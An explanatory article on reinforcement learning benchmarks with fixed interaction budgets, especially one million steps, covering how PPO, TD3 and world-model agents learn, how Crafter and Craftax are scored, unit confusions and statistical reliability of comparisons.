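# Reinforcement learning benchmarks with a fixed budget of one million interactions: what they reveal and what they hide

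## Reinforcement learning, interaction budgets and the one-million-step convention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which in research is usually a video game or a physics simulation. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and picks an action. The environment then responds with a new observation and a number called the reward. One such exchange is an interaction, or environment step. An episode is a series of interactions that ends when, for example, the player dies or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities,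 and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights to increase the return.

Researchers track this process with a learning curve, which plots return against the number of interactions so far. The curve starts near the level of random play, usually climbs, and at some point flattens. Two agents' curves can cross if one climbs early and levels off while the other starts slowly and ends higher. So a claim that one algorithm beats another is incomplete without the number of interactions at which they were compared. Some benchmarks fix this number in advance by setting an interaction budget, the total number of interactions an agent may use for learning before researchers compare it with others. Many of these benchmarks set the budget at one million.

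### How agents learn from interactions

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common baseline in this literature. PPO alternates between collecting data and training on it. To collect a batch, the current policy acts for a fixed number of steps in each of several parallel copies of the environment, called workers. For every action in the batch, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected in that situation. Training then makes several passes over the batch, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Without some restraint, repeated passes often change the policy so much that performance collapses, so PPO caps the benefit of any change. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent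 took it, PPO maximizes the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ε is typically 0.2 and "clip" holds r between the two limits. With that setting, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. After the last pass, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one.

An agent with a replay memory keeps its old data and can train on it again. A widely used example is TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). It stores every interaction and, after each new step, trains on 100 stored interactions drawn at random, so over a full run it uses each one about a hundred times on average. Most of this data comes from earlier versions of the policy, so TD3 cannot simply reinforce whatever worked. Instead it trains additional networks to estimate how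 much return will follow from a given action in a given situation, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Because these estimates build on one another, their errors can accumulate, so TD3 keeps two estimates and uses the lower.

A world model is a network that learns to predict the environment's next observation and reward from recent observations and a proposed action. Once its predictions are good enough, the agent can practise inside it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, which repeatedly plays the real game for a while, trains the model on the recorded frames, and improves the policy with PPO inside the model. Small prediction errors compound when a model runs on its own output, so SimPLe typically restarts the simulated game from a real recorded frame every 50 steps. Over a whole run, the agent took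 15.2 million steps inside the model, but only its steps in the real game, about 100,000, count against the budget.

### Sample efficiency

Benchmarks with a fixed budget measure sample efficiency, a term researchers use in two ways. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as how well an agent performs after a given number of interactions. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) reserves the term for how many interactions an agent needs to reach a given return.

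Comparing agents by their return after a fixed number of steps can give quite different numbers from comparing the steps they need to reach the same return, even in the same experiment. On a set of simulated robot tasks with a budget of 100,000 steps, Srinivas and colleagues report that their agent's median performance was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent with a world model. Measured by the steps needed to reach the same return, their agent was 4.5 times as efficient. When learning curves flatten, the slower learner can need many more steps to close a moderate gap in return. A leaderboard at one million interactions shows only the difference in return at that budget.

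The practical case for sample efficiency comes from outside simulation. Srinivas and colleagues cite a robot-grasping project that needed many robot arms and several months to collect its data. Ye and colleagues grant that needing a lot of data may matter less in games and simulators, but argue that it determines whether reinforcement learning is usable at all in areas such as robotic manipulation and healthcare. In a benchmark, the scarcity is artificial because the simulator could supply more interactions than the rules allow.

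Sample efficiency is easy to confuse with speed, but a faster simulator shortens wall-clock time, the real time a training run takes on given hardware, without helping the agent learn more from each interaction. Sample efficiency also differs from compute efficiency, which is performance for a given amount of calculation. SimPLe reduces the number of real interactions it needs by using about 150 times as many simulated ones, so it can look sample-efficient but compute-inefficient.

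Final performance, the level an agent reaches late in training, is another distinct measure. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, one of them ACER, on 49 Atari games and scored the same runs in two ways. PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18 when scored by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. ACER won 28 and PPO won 19 when scored by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

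### One million steps in continuous control

Researchers used the one-million-step budget in continuous control before they used it in survival games. In continuous control, the agent sets the forces on the joints of a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a running "half-cheetah", usually in the MuJoCo physics engine. Schulman and colleagues had to try many settings for each variant of their algorithm, PPO, so they chose a "computationally cheap benchmark" of seven MuJoCo tasks with one million steps of training on each. They kept the same length when they compared PPO with other algorithms. OpenAI, where they worked, also published results for Baselines, its public collection of reference implementations, at one million steps on MuJoCo and ten million on Atari.

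One million steps was not yet a settled convention. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained for two million steps on some of the same tasks. They were concerned that published results for a single algorithm disagreed widely. In one experiment, they ran TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on the half-cheetah with identical settings, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random choices in a run). They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, the two groups appeared to come from different distributions. Different code for the same algorithm also gave very different results. Henderson and colleagues asked for more runs, significance tests and full reporting of settings. A common budget also makes results easier to compare, but it removes only one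 of several sources of disagreement.

Sample efficiency was meanwhile becoming a selling point. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), who introduced another replay-based algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic*, wrote that one of two main obstacles to using existing methods on complex real-world problems was the very large amount of data they needed. The TD3 paper of the same year has the format that later work repeats: one million steps per task, a ten-episode test every 5,000 steps, and ten random seeds. The code for PPO and two other competitors came from OpenAI's Baselines. On the half-cheetah task, TD3's best average return within the million steps was 9,637, against 1,795 for PPO. On the much easier task of balancing a pendulum, both reached 1,000.

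*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) follows this format exactly, and *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) still tests its agents every 5,000 steps. But SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark*, from early 2026, apparently trains for four to ten million steps on MuJoCo tasks. Still, researchers who want to compare a new algorithm with published results have a good reason to stop at one million steps, whatever the original reason for that limit was.

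### Smaller budgets: Atari 100k and DeepMind Control

Atari 100k came from the SimPLe project. Kaiser and colleagues noted that people learn Atari games in minutes, while some of the best algorithms needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps. They limited each agent to 100,000 interactions per game, on 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit equals 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Ye and colleagues put the more usual protocol of 200 million frames at around 925 hours.

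Part of what looks like a difference between algorithms may be a difference in tuning, because good settings for one budget can be poor settings for another. In the first results at this budget, SimPLe, which uses a world model, beat Rainbow, a strong agent with a replay memory, on almost every game. But Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for one million steps. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, each agent was ahead on 13 of the 26 games.

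The budget for the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robot tasks, has a clearer rationale. Srinivas and colleagues explain that researchers set it at 500,000 steps because agents that read the simulator's internal state, instead of learning from images, are close to their best performance on many tasks by then. Researchers also measure performance at 100,000 steps to capture early learning. The PPO paper gives no comparable justification for using one million steps on MuJoCo, a number that was practical to run.

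### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) applied the one-million-step budget to a more varied kind of task. It introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, so an agent gains nothing by memorizing a sequence of moves. The agent sees a small colour image of its immediate surroundings, with its health and possessions shown underneath, and chooses among 17 actions. It has to eat, drink, sleep and survive zombies, which are more numerous at night. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

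Crafter has 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting a sapling or drinking water. Others require a long chain of earlier steps. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, with small adjustments for health lost or regained. The official Crafter score averages success rates in a way that favours unlocking many different achievements over reliably unlocking a few easy ones. Crafter was designed to test many abilities in one environment, whereas older suites required separate training on dozens of games.

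Hafner gives agents one million interactions on Crafter. He argues in a footnote that a larger budget would make high scores easier to reach but would produce "a comparison of compute resources rather than algorithm quality". The paper mentions five million steps at one point, but its protocol and benchmark experiments all use one million. Later users have not always kept to that limit, so a Crafter result means little without its budget. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), for example, compares methods after ten million frames.

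### Craftax-Classic and Craftax

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call Crafter's budget of one million interactions very limiting compared with those of other benchmarks. They say that in practice it had turned Crafter into a test of sample efficiency, much like Atari 100k. They were interested in open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps discovering new things to do. They argue that such learning should by definition have no fixed number of samples, and that any practical limit should be high enough for interesting behaviour to emerge.

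Craftax-Classic is a version of the game Crafter rebuilt in JAX, a programming library that lets the game and the training run together on a graphics processor. It runs up to 250 times faster than the original. The rules are almost the same, apart from details such as a cap on how many creatures can exist at once. Agents can receive either images like those in the original or a symbolic observation of 1,345 numbers describing the visible map and the player's condition. Given a billion interactions, a PPO agent reached about 90 percent of the maximum return.

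That result suggests that much of Crafter's difficulty came from the budget, since PPO had done poorly on the original game with one million interactions. The comparison is imperfect because agents in the original had to learn from images, and symbolic observations remove the need to learn to interpret them.

With the classic game nearly solved, the same researchers made a harder one, Craftax. It has nine floors connected by ladders, including caves, dungeons, levels of fire and ice, and a final floor with a boss fight. It has 43 actions and 19 kinds of creature, compared with three kinds in the classic game. The effect of each potion colour changes at random between episodes, so the agent has to learn it by experiment. The 65 achievements fall into four levels of difficulty worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points, for a maximum reward of 226, and researchers usually report return as a percentage of that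 maximum. The designers weighted the achievements because in early trials, when each was worth one point, agents learned to avoid the dungeons, where they tended to die quickly. One of the designers, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours to complete every achievement in a single run.

Matthews and colleagues set two interaction budgets for Craftax. The Craftax-1B Challenge allows one billion interactions and is meant for research on exploration, long-term planning and continual learning. At five actions a second, roughly the designers' own pace, this would take more than six years of uninterrupted play. The Craftax-1M Challenge allows one million, or about 56 hours at the same pace. It is openly a test of sample efficiency, though they had complained that Crafter had become one. They offer it mainly because a run can finish in seconds, which lets researchers test ideas quickly.

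The disagreement with Hafner is narrower than it looks, because his argument was about the computation required and still applies to some agents. It mostly no longer applies to PPO on Craftax, where a billion interactions take about an hour on one consumer graphics card. But for an agent that does much more calculation per interaction, such as one that trains a large world model, a billion interactions can still require too much computation, and a comparison at that scale would again favour whoever has the most hardware.

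### One million beside other budgets

Published budgets use different units. Matthews and colleagues give the standard Atari budget as 200 million interactions, but that figure counts frames. At four frames per action, it equals 50 million interactions, the conversion given in the Autonomous Learning Library's *Benchmark Performance*. Steps in DeepMind Control can also outnumber the agent's decisions if it repeats each action. The largest budgets are those of Craftax-1B and the dungeon game NetHack.

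| Benchmark | Budget as usually stated (per game or task) | Actions chosen by the agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 frames | 100,000 | Kaiser and colleagues |
| DeepMind Control | 500,000 steps | at most 500,000 | Srinivas and colleagues |
| MuJoCo tasks | 1 million steps | 1 million | Schulman and colleagues |
| Crafter | 1 million steps | 1 million | Hafner |
| Craftax-1M | 1 million steps | 1 million | Matthews and colleagues |
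| Atari, full protocol | 200 million frames | 50 million | Autonomous Learning Library |
| NetHack | 1 billion steps | 1 billion | Hafner |
| Craftax-1B | 1 billion steps | 1 billion | Matthews and colleagues |

One million interactions is ten times the budget of Atari 100k, a fiftieth of that of the full Atari protocol and a thousandth of what NetHack researchers use. On Craftax, it is 0.1 percent of the experience that the game's designers considered suitable for studying exploration and planning.

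## What counts as an interaction and how the result is scored

Two groups that both stop at one million steps can still measure different things. They may define a step differently, score different episodes, use different scoring formulas or give their agents different observations.

### Frames, steps and decisions

Confusion over units comes mainly from action repeat, which Atari researchers also call frame skipping. An action repeated for four frames counts as one interaction, because the agent makes one decision and receives one new observation.

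*Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) puts the Atari 100k budget at 1/500 of the usual 200 million frames. Dividing the 100,000 interactions by 200 million without converting them to frames gives 1/2,000 instead.

Continuous control has the same problem. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns inside a world model, and counted each repeat of an action as a separate step. The agent gets one million steps to control simulated robots from images, but each action lasts two steps, so it makes only 500,000 decisions. When it reads measurements of the robot's body instead of images, it gets 500,000 steps and makes 250,000 decisions.

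*Simulus* (2025), which introduced another agent with a world model, gives budgets of 100,000 steps for Atari 100k, 500,000 for robot control and one million for Craftax-1M. These steps are probably not all the same unit. An Atari step is one decision by the agent, but a control step probably is not, because the paper reports its control results alongside DreamerV3's published ones.

Crafter and Craftax avoid the problem because each action lasts exactly one step, so it makes no difference that Hafner calls the same million "steps" in one place and "frames" in another. Useless actions still count as interactions, such as trying to make a pickaxe without any wood.

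When researchers run several copies of an environment at once, they add up the steps from every copy. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) run 48 copies of Craftax-Classic for 96 steps each between updates. Each round therefore uses 4,608 interactions, and the budget of one million lasts about 217 rounds.

This ambiguity affects any quantity measured per step. The replay ratio usually means the number of gradient steps per interaction, but Hafner and colleagues define it as the number of recorded time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects. By their definition, DreamerV3 has a replay ratio of 32 on the full Atari benchmark. Each gradient step uses a batch of 1,024 time steps, so the agent takes one gradient step per 32 decisions, or 128 frames. By the usual definition, its replay ratio is 1/32.

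### Which episodes count

Researchers also have to decide which episodes to score. They can average over all of training, average over a stretch near the end, or stop the learning and run separate test episodes. The choice can change which algorithm wins, as happened when Schulman and colleagues scored the same Atari runs over all of training and over the last 100 episodes.

The official Crafter score covers all of training. Hafner defines an achievement's success rate as the share of all episodes up to the millionth step in which the agent unlocks it at least once. Early episodes, when the agent still plays badly, therefore count as much as late ones. As a group they often count for more, because an agent that dies quickly plays more episodes in the same number of steps.

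Suppose an agent survives for 200 steps on average in the first half of training and 500 in the second, so it plays 2,500 episodes in the first half and 1,000 in the second. If it never collects iron in the first half and always does in the second, its official success rate for iron is 29 percent, even though it now succeeds every time.

Hafner calculates return from only the last 100,000 steps, so the score and the return in his main results describe different periods. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly average return on Craftax-Classic over the final 50,000 interactions to smooth out variation, but keep the score cumulative. Between 500,000 and one million interactions, their agent's return rose from 63.1 to 72.5 percent and its score from 20.1 to 35.6 percent. The final score still includes the episodes from the first 500,000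 interactions, so it probably understates what the agent could do by the end.

Separate test episodes avoid this mixture. During these episodes the agent plays without learning, and its steps do not count against the budget. Kim and colleagues use 1,000 test episodes at the end of training on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, and 100 per game on Atari 100k, so readers have to check what "return" means for each benchmark.

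When a method changes the episodes an agent trains on, the agent also needs to be tested on ordinary episodes. In one experiment by Matthews and colleagues on the full Craftax game, a program edited the training worlds by swapping pairs of tiles. The agent collected diamonds in more than 30 percent of episodes in the worlds selected for training, but in only 7 percent in normally generated ones. Hafner and colleagues report that EfficientZero, the Atari agent of Ye and colleagues, also changes its episodes by resetting levels early to make its data more varied. They consider this an obstacle to a fair comparison.

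The best measure depends on the purpose. If mistakes during learning matter, as on a real robot, it makes sense to average the score over all of training. For someone who only wants the finished policy, tests at the end of training are more suitable. A much more lenient measure is whether an agent has ever succeeded. In the video game Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training the agents found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

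### The Crafter score

The Crafter score combines the success rates of the N = 22 achievements into one number. If s_i is the success rate of achievement i, written as a percentage from 0 to 100, then

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

The score is calculated by adding 1 to each of the 22 success rates, taking the geometric mean of the results (the 22nd root of their product) and subtracting 1. Without the added 1, a single achievement that the agent never unlocked would make the score zero.

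Return as a percentage of the maximum, by contrast, is the ordinary average of the same success rates, apart from the small rewards for health, as Dedieu and colleagues point out. The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. A specialist that unlocks 11 of the 22 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the others has a return of 50 percent but a score of only about 9 percent (the square root of 101, minus 1). A generalist that unlocks each achievement in 20 percent of episodes gets 20 percent on both measures.

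Hafner considers it meaningful progress when an agent goes from never collecting a diamond to collecting one in 1 percent of episodes, but not when it goes from collecting wood in 90 percent of episodes to 95 percent. Under his formula, the improvement on diamonds raises S + 1 by about 3.2 percent and the improvement on wood by about 0.2 percent. However, the improvement on wood raises the return five times as much as the improvement on diamonds does.

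How strongly the formula favours breadth depends on whether success rates are expressed as percentages or fractions. It uses percentages, so the added 1 is small next to most of them. With fractions between 0 and 1, the same formula would give the specialist 0.41 and the generalist 0.20, and the specialist would score higher on both measures.

Score and return rank PPO and Rainbow differently in Hafner's own results. PPO had the higher score, 4.6 percent to 4.3, but Rainbow had the higher return, 5.0 to 4.2. The return gap is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence about which agent is better. The different measurement periods could also have caused the disagreement, but the published success rates suggest that the scoring formula is enough to cause it. Those rates cover all of training for both agents and add up to about 5.2 achievements per episode for Rainbow and 4.6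 for PPO. Rainbow was more reliable at easy achievements such as collecting saplings, while PPO more often made wooden tools and occasionally mined stone or coal.

The score also depends on the order of averaging. Hafner computes a score for each training run and then averages the scores. Suppose one run always unlocks half the achievements and another always unlocks the other half. Each run scores about 9 percent, and so does their average. Averaging the success rates across runs first would give 50 percent for every achievement and a score of 50 percent, although neither agent has broad abilities.

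Hafner warns that agents train to maximize reward and only indirectly improve their score, which can affect their ranking. It is safest to report both return and score, as Dedieu and colleagues do. Their best agent earned a higher return than human experts on Crafter but only about half the experts' score. On the full Craftax game, harder achievements earn more points, so return is no longer a plain average of success rates.

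### What the budget leaves out

In the training loop that Dedieu and colleagues published, only interactions with the real game count toward the budget. Each round starts with the agent playing the real game for 4,608 interactions. PPO then trains the policy on the new data, and the world model trains on stored data for 500 updates. Once the agent has used 200,000 interactions, each round also includes 150 policy updates on imagined experience.

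The budget therefore doesn't count gradient steps or imagined experience. The researchers report that their best agent without a world model finished its million interactions in 15 minutes, while their best agent with one took nearly 13 hours. A leaderboard sorted by return at one million interactions doesn't show this difference.

Interactions used for tuning also don't count towards the final agent's million. Matthews and colleagues, for example, chose the PPO settings for Craftax-1M by random search, which used separate interactions for the trial runs. Pretraining isn't counted either, so an agent that has already learned from text, videos or other games still starts with its counter at zero.

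Knowledge that people build into an agent's design is the hardest thing to count. Dedieu and colleagues excluded one method from their comparison because it used outside knowledge of how Crafter's achievements depend on one another, and they used that method's simpler baseline instead. But their own best agent cuts each image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels, the size of the game's tiles, and they acknowledge that this size is outside information. Knowing the tile size is a smaller advantage than knowing those dependencies, but neither kind of knowledge came from the agent's million interactions, and the budget includes no rule for how much of it to allow.

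### Symbolic and pixel observations

Two agents can also use the same million interactions on the same game and receive quite different information. Hafner lets researchers read Crafter's exact inventory and a labelled map for debugging, but restricts agents to the image. Craftax's symbolic observations give agents much of the inventory and map information directly.

In Craftax-Classic, the agent sees 63 tiles. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists 21 numbers for each tile: 17 for the type of ground or block and four for creatures. Another 22 numbers give the inventory, health, hunger and similar facts, for a total of 1,345. The full game has 99 visible tiles with 83 numbers each, plus 51 other numbers, for a total of 8,268.

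*GlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that includes Craftax, explains that an agent learning from images must work out for itself what the terrain and creatures are, which way the player is facing, and what equipment and resource levels the panel shows. Matthews and colleagues had to draw the full game's images at a higher resolution than Crafter's because many of the inventory digits were otherwise indistinguishable.

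Matthews and colleagues argue that pixels add little to the abilities they want to study, such as exploration and memory, and symbolic observations run about ten times faster. They therefore defined Craftax-1M for symbolic observations only. Later researchers have nevertheless compared agents with different inputs after one million interactions on the full game:

| Agent | Observations | Return (% of maximum) |
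|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent without a world model, as cited by Dedieu and colleagues | symbolic | 2.3 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, without a world model | images | 4.63 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, with a world model | images | 5.44 |
| *Simulus*, as cited by Kim and colleagues | symbolic and continuous | 6.59 |
| Kim and colleagues | images | 7.09 |

Dedieu and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs differ. Learning from images is presumably harder, so their agents' lead over the earlier one is, if anything, more impressive than it looks. But the agents also differ in their networks and training methods, so we can't tell from the table how much the input matters. Separating these effects would require running the same agent on both kinds of observation.

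Whether an agent receives symbols or images probably matters most at small budgets. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent trained on symbolic Craftax-Classic, with its games converted to images only so that people could look at them. The conversion is simple because the game reuses a fixed set of textures, but an agent that starts from images must use interactions to learn what those textures mean. Learning this might take a trivial share of the 10 billion steps that the study's agent had trained for, but it could take a substantial share of one million.

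The game a paper names may not be the one it used. *AGWM* (2026) reports results on "Craftax", but the 17 actions and 1,345 numbers per observation it lists are those of Craftax-Classic, a much easier game. Crafter and Craftax-Classic are more alike, but results on them may still differ. One method had reached a return of 46.9 percent and a score of 15.6 on Crafter. When Dedieu and colleagues reimplemented it on Craftax-Classic, its return was 47.4 percent but its score was 10.7. The difference could come from the game, the new code or the way the score was computed.

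In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared two standard one-legged tasks that are both called "hopper", one from OpenAI's Gym collection and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 30 random seeds. The DeepMind hopper has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes continue after it falls. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, solved the Gym version but struggled on the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, two agents with learned models, did at least as well as soft actor-critic on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. When Voelcker and colleagues let the Gym episodes continue after a fall, MBPO struggled but the other two did about as well as before, so the rule for ending episodes does not alone explain the difference.

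## Why short runs speed up research, and what that does to the evidence

A million interactions can take seconds or hours, depending largely on where the game runs. Traditionally, the game runs on the computer's main processor (CPU), and the neural network that picks actions runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so observations must travel to the GPU and actions back at every step. Matthews and colleagues avoided these transfers by writing Craftax in JAX, which can compile the game, the agent and PPO's training step into one program that runs entirely on the GPU. That program can also advance thousands of copies of the game at once. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) likewise attributes the speed of such environments to many parallel workers and the absence of transfers between processors.

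JAX also requires the size of every array to be fixed in advance, so Craftax simulates the maximum number of creatures at every step, even when fewer are present. When many copies of the game run together, the program has to compute both branches of a conditional and keep one result. Craftax would therefore have to generate a new nine-floor world for every copy at every step, in case the player has just died, and discard more than 99 percent of them. Matthews and colleagues instead generate one new world for every 16 copies and give it to a copy that needs one, which roughly doubles the speed.

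### From ten minutes to a few seconds

To measure speed, Matthews and colleagues timed whole training runs on one desktop machine with a consumer graphics card. For each game, they kept doubling the number of workers until the machine ran out of memory. The table gives the best speed they found, with run times calculated from it.

| Game | Steps per second (best case) | Workers | One million steps | One billion steps |
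|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 4,096 | 2.5 seconds | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 4,096 | 3.7 seconds | 62 minutes |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 64 | 3 minutes | 2.1 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 1,024 | 10.5 minutes | 7.3 days |

Real million-step runs on Craftax are slower than this. With 4,096 workers, each copy of the game would get only 244 steps, and Matthews and colleagues use far fewer workers for Craftax-1M. Simulation on a GPU loses much of its advantage when few copies run at once. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that *CRAX*, their GPU-based benchmark for training agents under safety constraints, was slower than an older CPU-based benchmark with few copies. The program also has to compile before its first step, which matters more in a run of a few seconds than in one of an hour.

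The comparison with Crafter is also somewhat unfair, because only the Crafter agents had to learn from images. Symbolic observations make Craftax ten times as fast, so without them its speed advantage over Crafter is probably closer to 20-fold than 200-fold.

Still, even a minute is a short wait, and the way Matthews and colleagues tuned PPO shows what such "almost instantaneous results", as they call them, make possible. For the billion-step benchmark, they started from informally chosen settings and varied one at a time, with a single run for each value. One pass through their listed values takes about 16 runs, or most of a day on one card. Trying every combination would take 2,430 runs and more than three months, so they could easily have missed settings that work well only together.

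Runs on Craftax-1M were short enough for a random search, in which each trial uses a randomly drawn combination of settings. The listed values allow 17,280 combinations. At the best-case speed, one card could run all of them in 18 hours, although the number tried is not reported.

Short runs could plausibly lead to better science, though speed alone doesn't guarantee it. Supporters argue that short runs let researchers repeat each experiment more often, test more variations of a method, and search for new algorithms automatically. They also argue that more people can take part.

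### More runs per comparison

Repetition matters because identical training runs can end very differently, as Henderson and colleagues showed with their two groups of five. Atari 100k made it practical to study the problem thoroughly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on all 26 games. Most published comparisons had used three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small sets of runs from their 100 to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported.

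The results varied so much that a few runs could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. For example, published scores had placed one version of Rainbow, OTR, above another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. At the time, researchers usually compared algorithms by their median score across games, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median required 50 to 100 runs. They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised. They needed 25 runs to detect a 25 percent improvement in the median and 100 to detect a 10 percent improvement.

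Papers also scored agents differently. Srinivas and colleagues evaluated their agent, CURL, with a method based on maximum scores, while others reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring method to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published results, although the field had considered CURL the better agent.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, researchers sort the scores, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With nine scores, they drop two from each end and average the middle five. For a set of games, they first rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a typical human gets 1, then pool the runs from all games. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to one extreme score than an ordinary mean, and it varies less from sample to sample than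 the median.

They also wanted researchers to report a range instead of a single number, and suggested bootstrap intervals. With ten runs, for example, a computer draws ten scores at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95 percent of those averages. With several games, a stratified bootstrap draws separately from each game's runs, so that every game keeps its weight. The method can't make up for missing data, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

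On a single game such as Craftax, the interquartile mean can also hide failures. If an agent fails to learn in one run out of five, all of the failed runs can fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. Judging reliability therefore requires looking at the individual runs too.

Recent papers follow this advice unevenly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 seeds, interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) started with three seeds and later used nine, also with interquartile means and bootstrap intervals. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and reports ordinary means with bootstrap intervals. Other papers report less. *PACE* (2026) gives means and standard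 deviations for its results on Craftax-1B, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* aggregates its Crafter results over five seeds. These few examples don't show how common each practice is.

Readers also need to check what the error bars show. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, measures the uncertainty of their average. Matthews and colleagues shade one standard error around their learning curves. With ten seeds, that band is about a third as wide as a standard deviation band and less than half as wide as a 95 percent confidence interval.

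The number of runs needed depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in their benchmark with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95 percent interval typically extended about 90 percent of the average score in each direction with two seeds, 40 percent with three, and 22 percent with five. Adding more seeds after that helped little. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30 percent with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

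Tomilin and colleagues could do this because their simulator is fast. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year on the older benchmark. But each of their runs lasted 500 million steps, so their work supports using fast simulators rather than small budgets.

Researchers also have to use the saved time to run more seeds. Matthews and colleagues ran their main comparisons with ten seeds at both one billion and one million interactions. At the best-case speed, 100 seeds at one million interactions would have taken about six minutes per algorithm.

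A fast game also helps little if the agent is slow. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) argue in *Atari-5* that faster Atari simulators had saved little, because training the policy takes much more computation than running the game. A faster simulator would likewise save little for agents that spend hours training a world model on their million interactions.

### More tuning and more chances to be lucky

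Testing more settings can expose unequal tuning, like that behind SimPLe's early lead over Rainbow on Atari 100k. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clipping limit, ε, from 0.3 to 0.1 in three methods based on PPO. The methods' rewards rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a competing method, FOCOPS. Without that test, readers could have concluded that FOCOPS was a better algorithm for the task.

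However, each extra trial is another chance to get a lucky score. Suppose all settings in a search are equally good and scores are normally distributed between runs. The best of ten trials will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the true return is 3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of 1,000 trials will appear to reach almost 4 percent. Something similar happens across a field when many laboratories try ideas on the same benchmark and publish only the ones that seem to work.

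Running the winning settings again with new seeds corrects the inflated score. Researchers who test many hypotheses also need a stricter standard of evidence. Among 20 comparisons between equally good methods, for example, about one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for instance with the Bonferroni method, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25 percent threshold. It also calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", and Matthews and colleagues ran only one seed for each setting they tried at one billion interactions.

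New seeds don't help if the settings are overfitted to the benchmark itself. The map changes in every episode of Craftax, but the rules, rewards and interaction budget stay the same, so a search may find settings that work well only for this game at this budget. Researchers can test the settings on games that the search never used, but they need a separate test to find out whether the settings also work at larger budgets.

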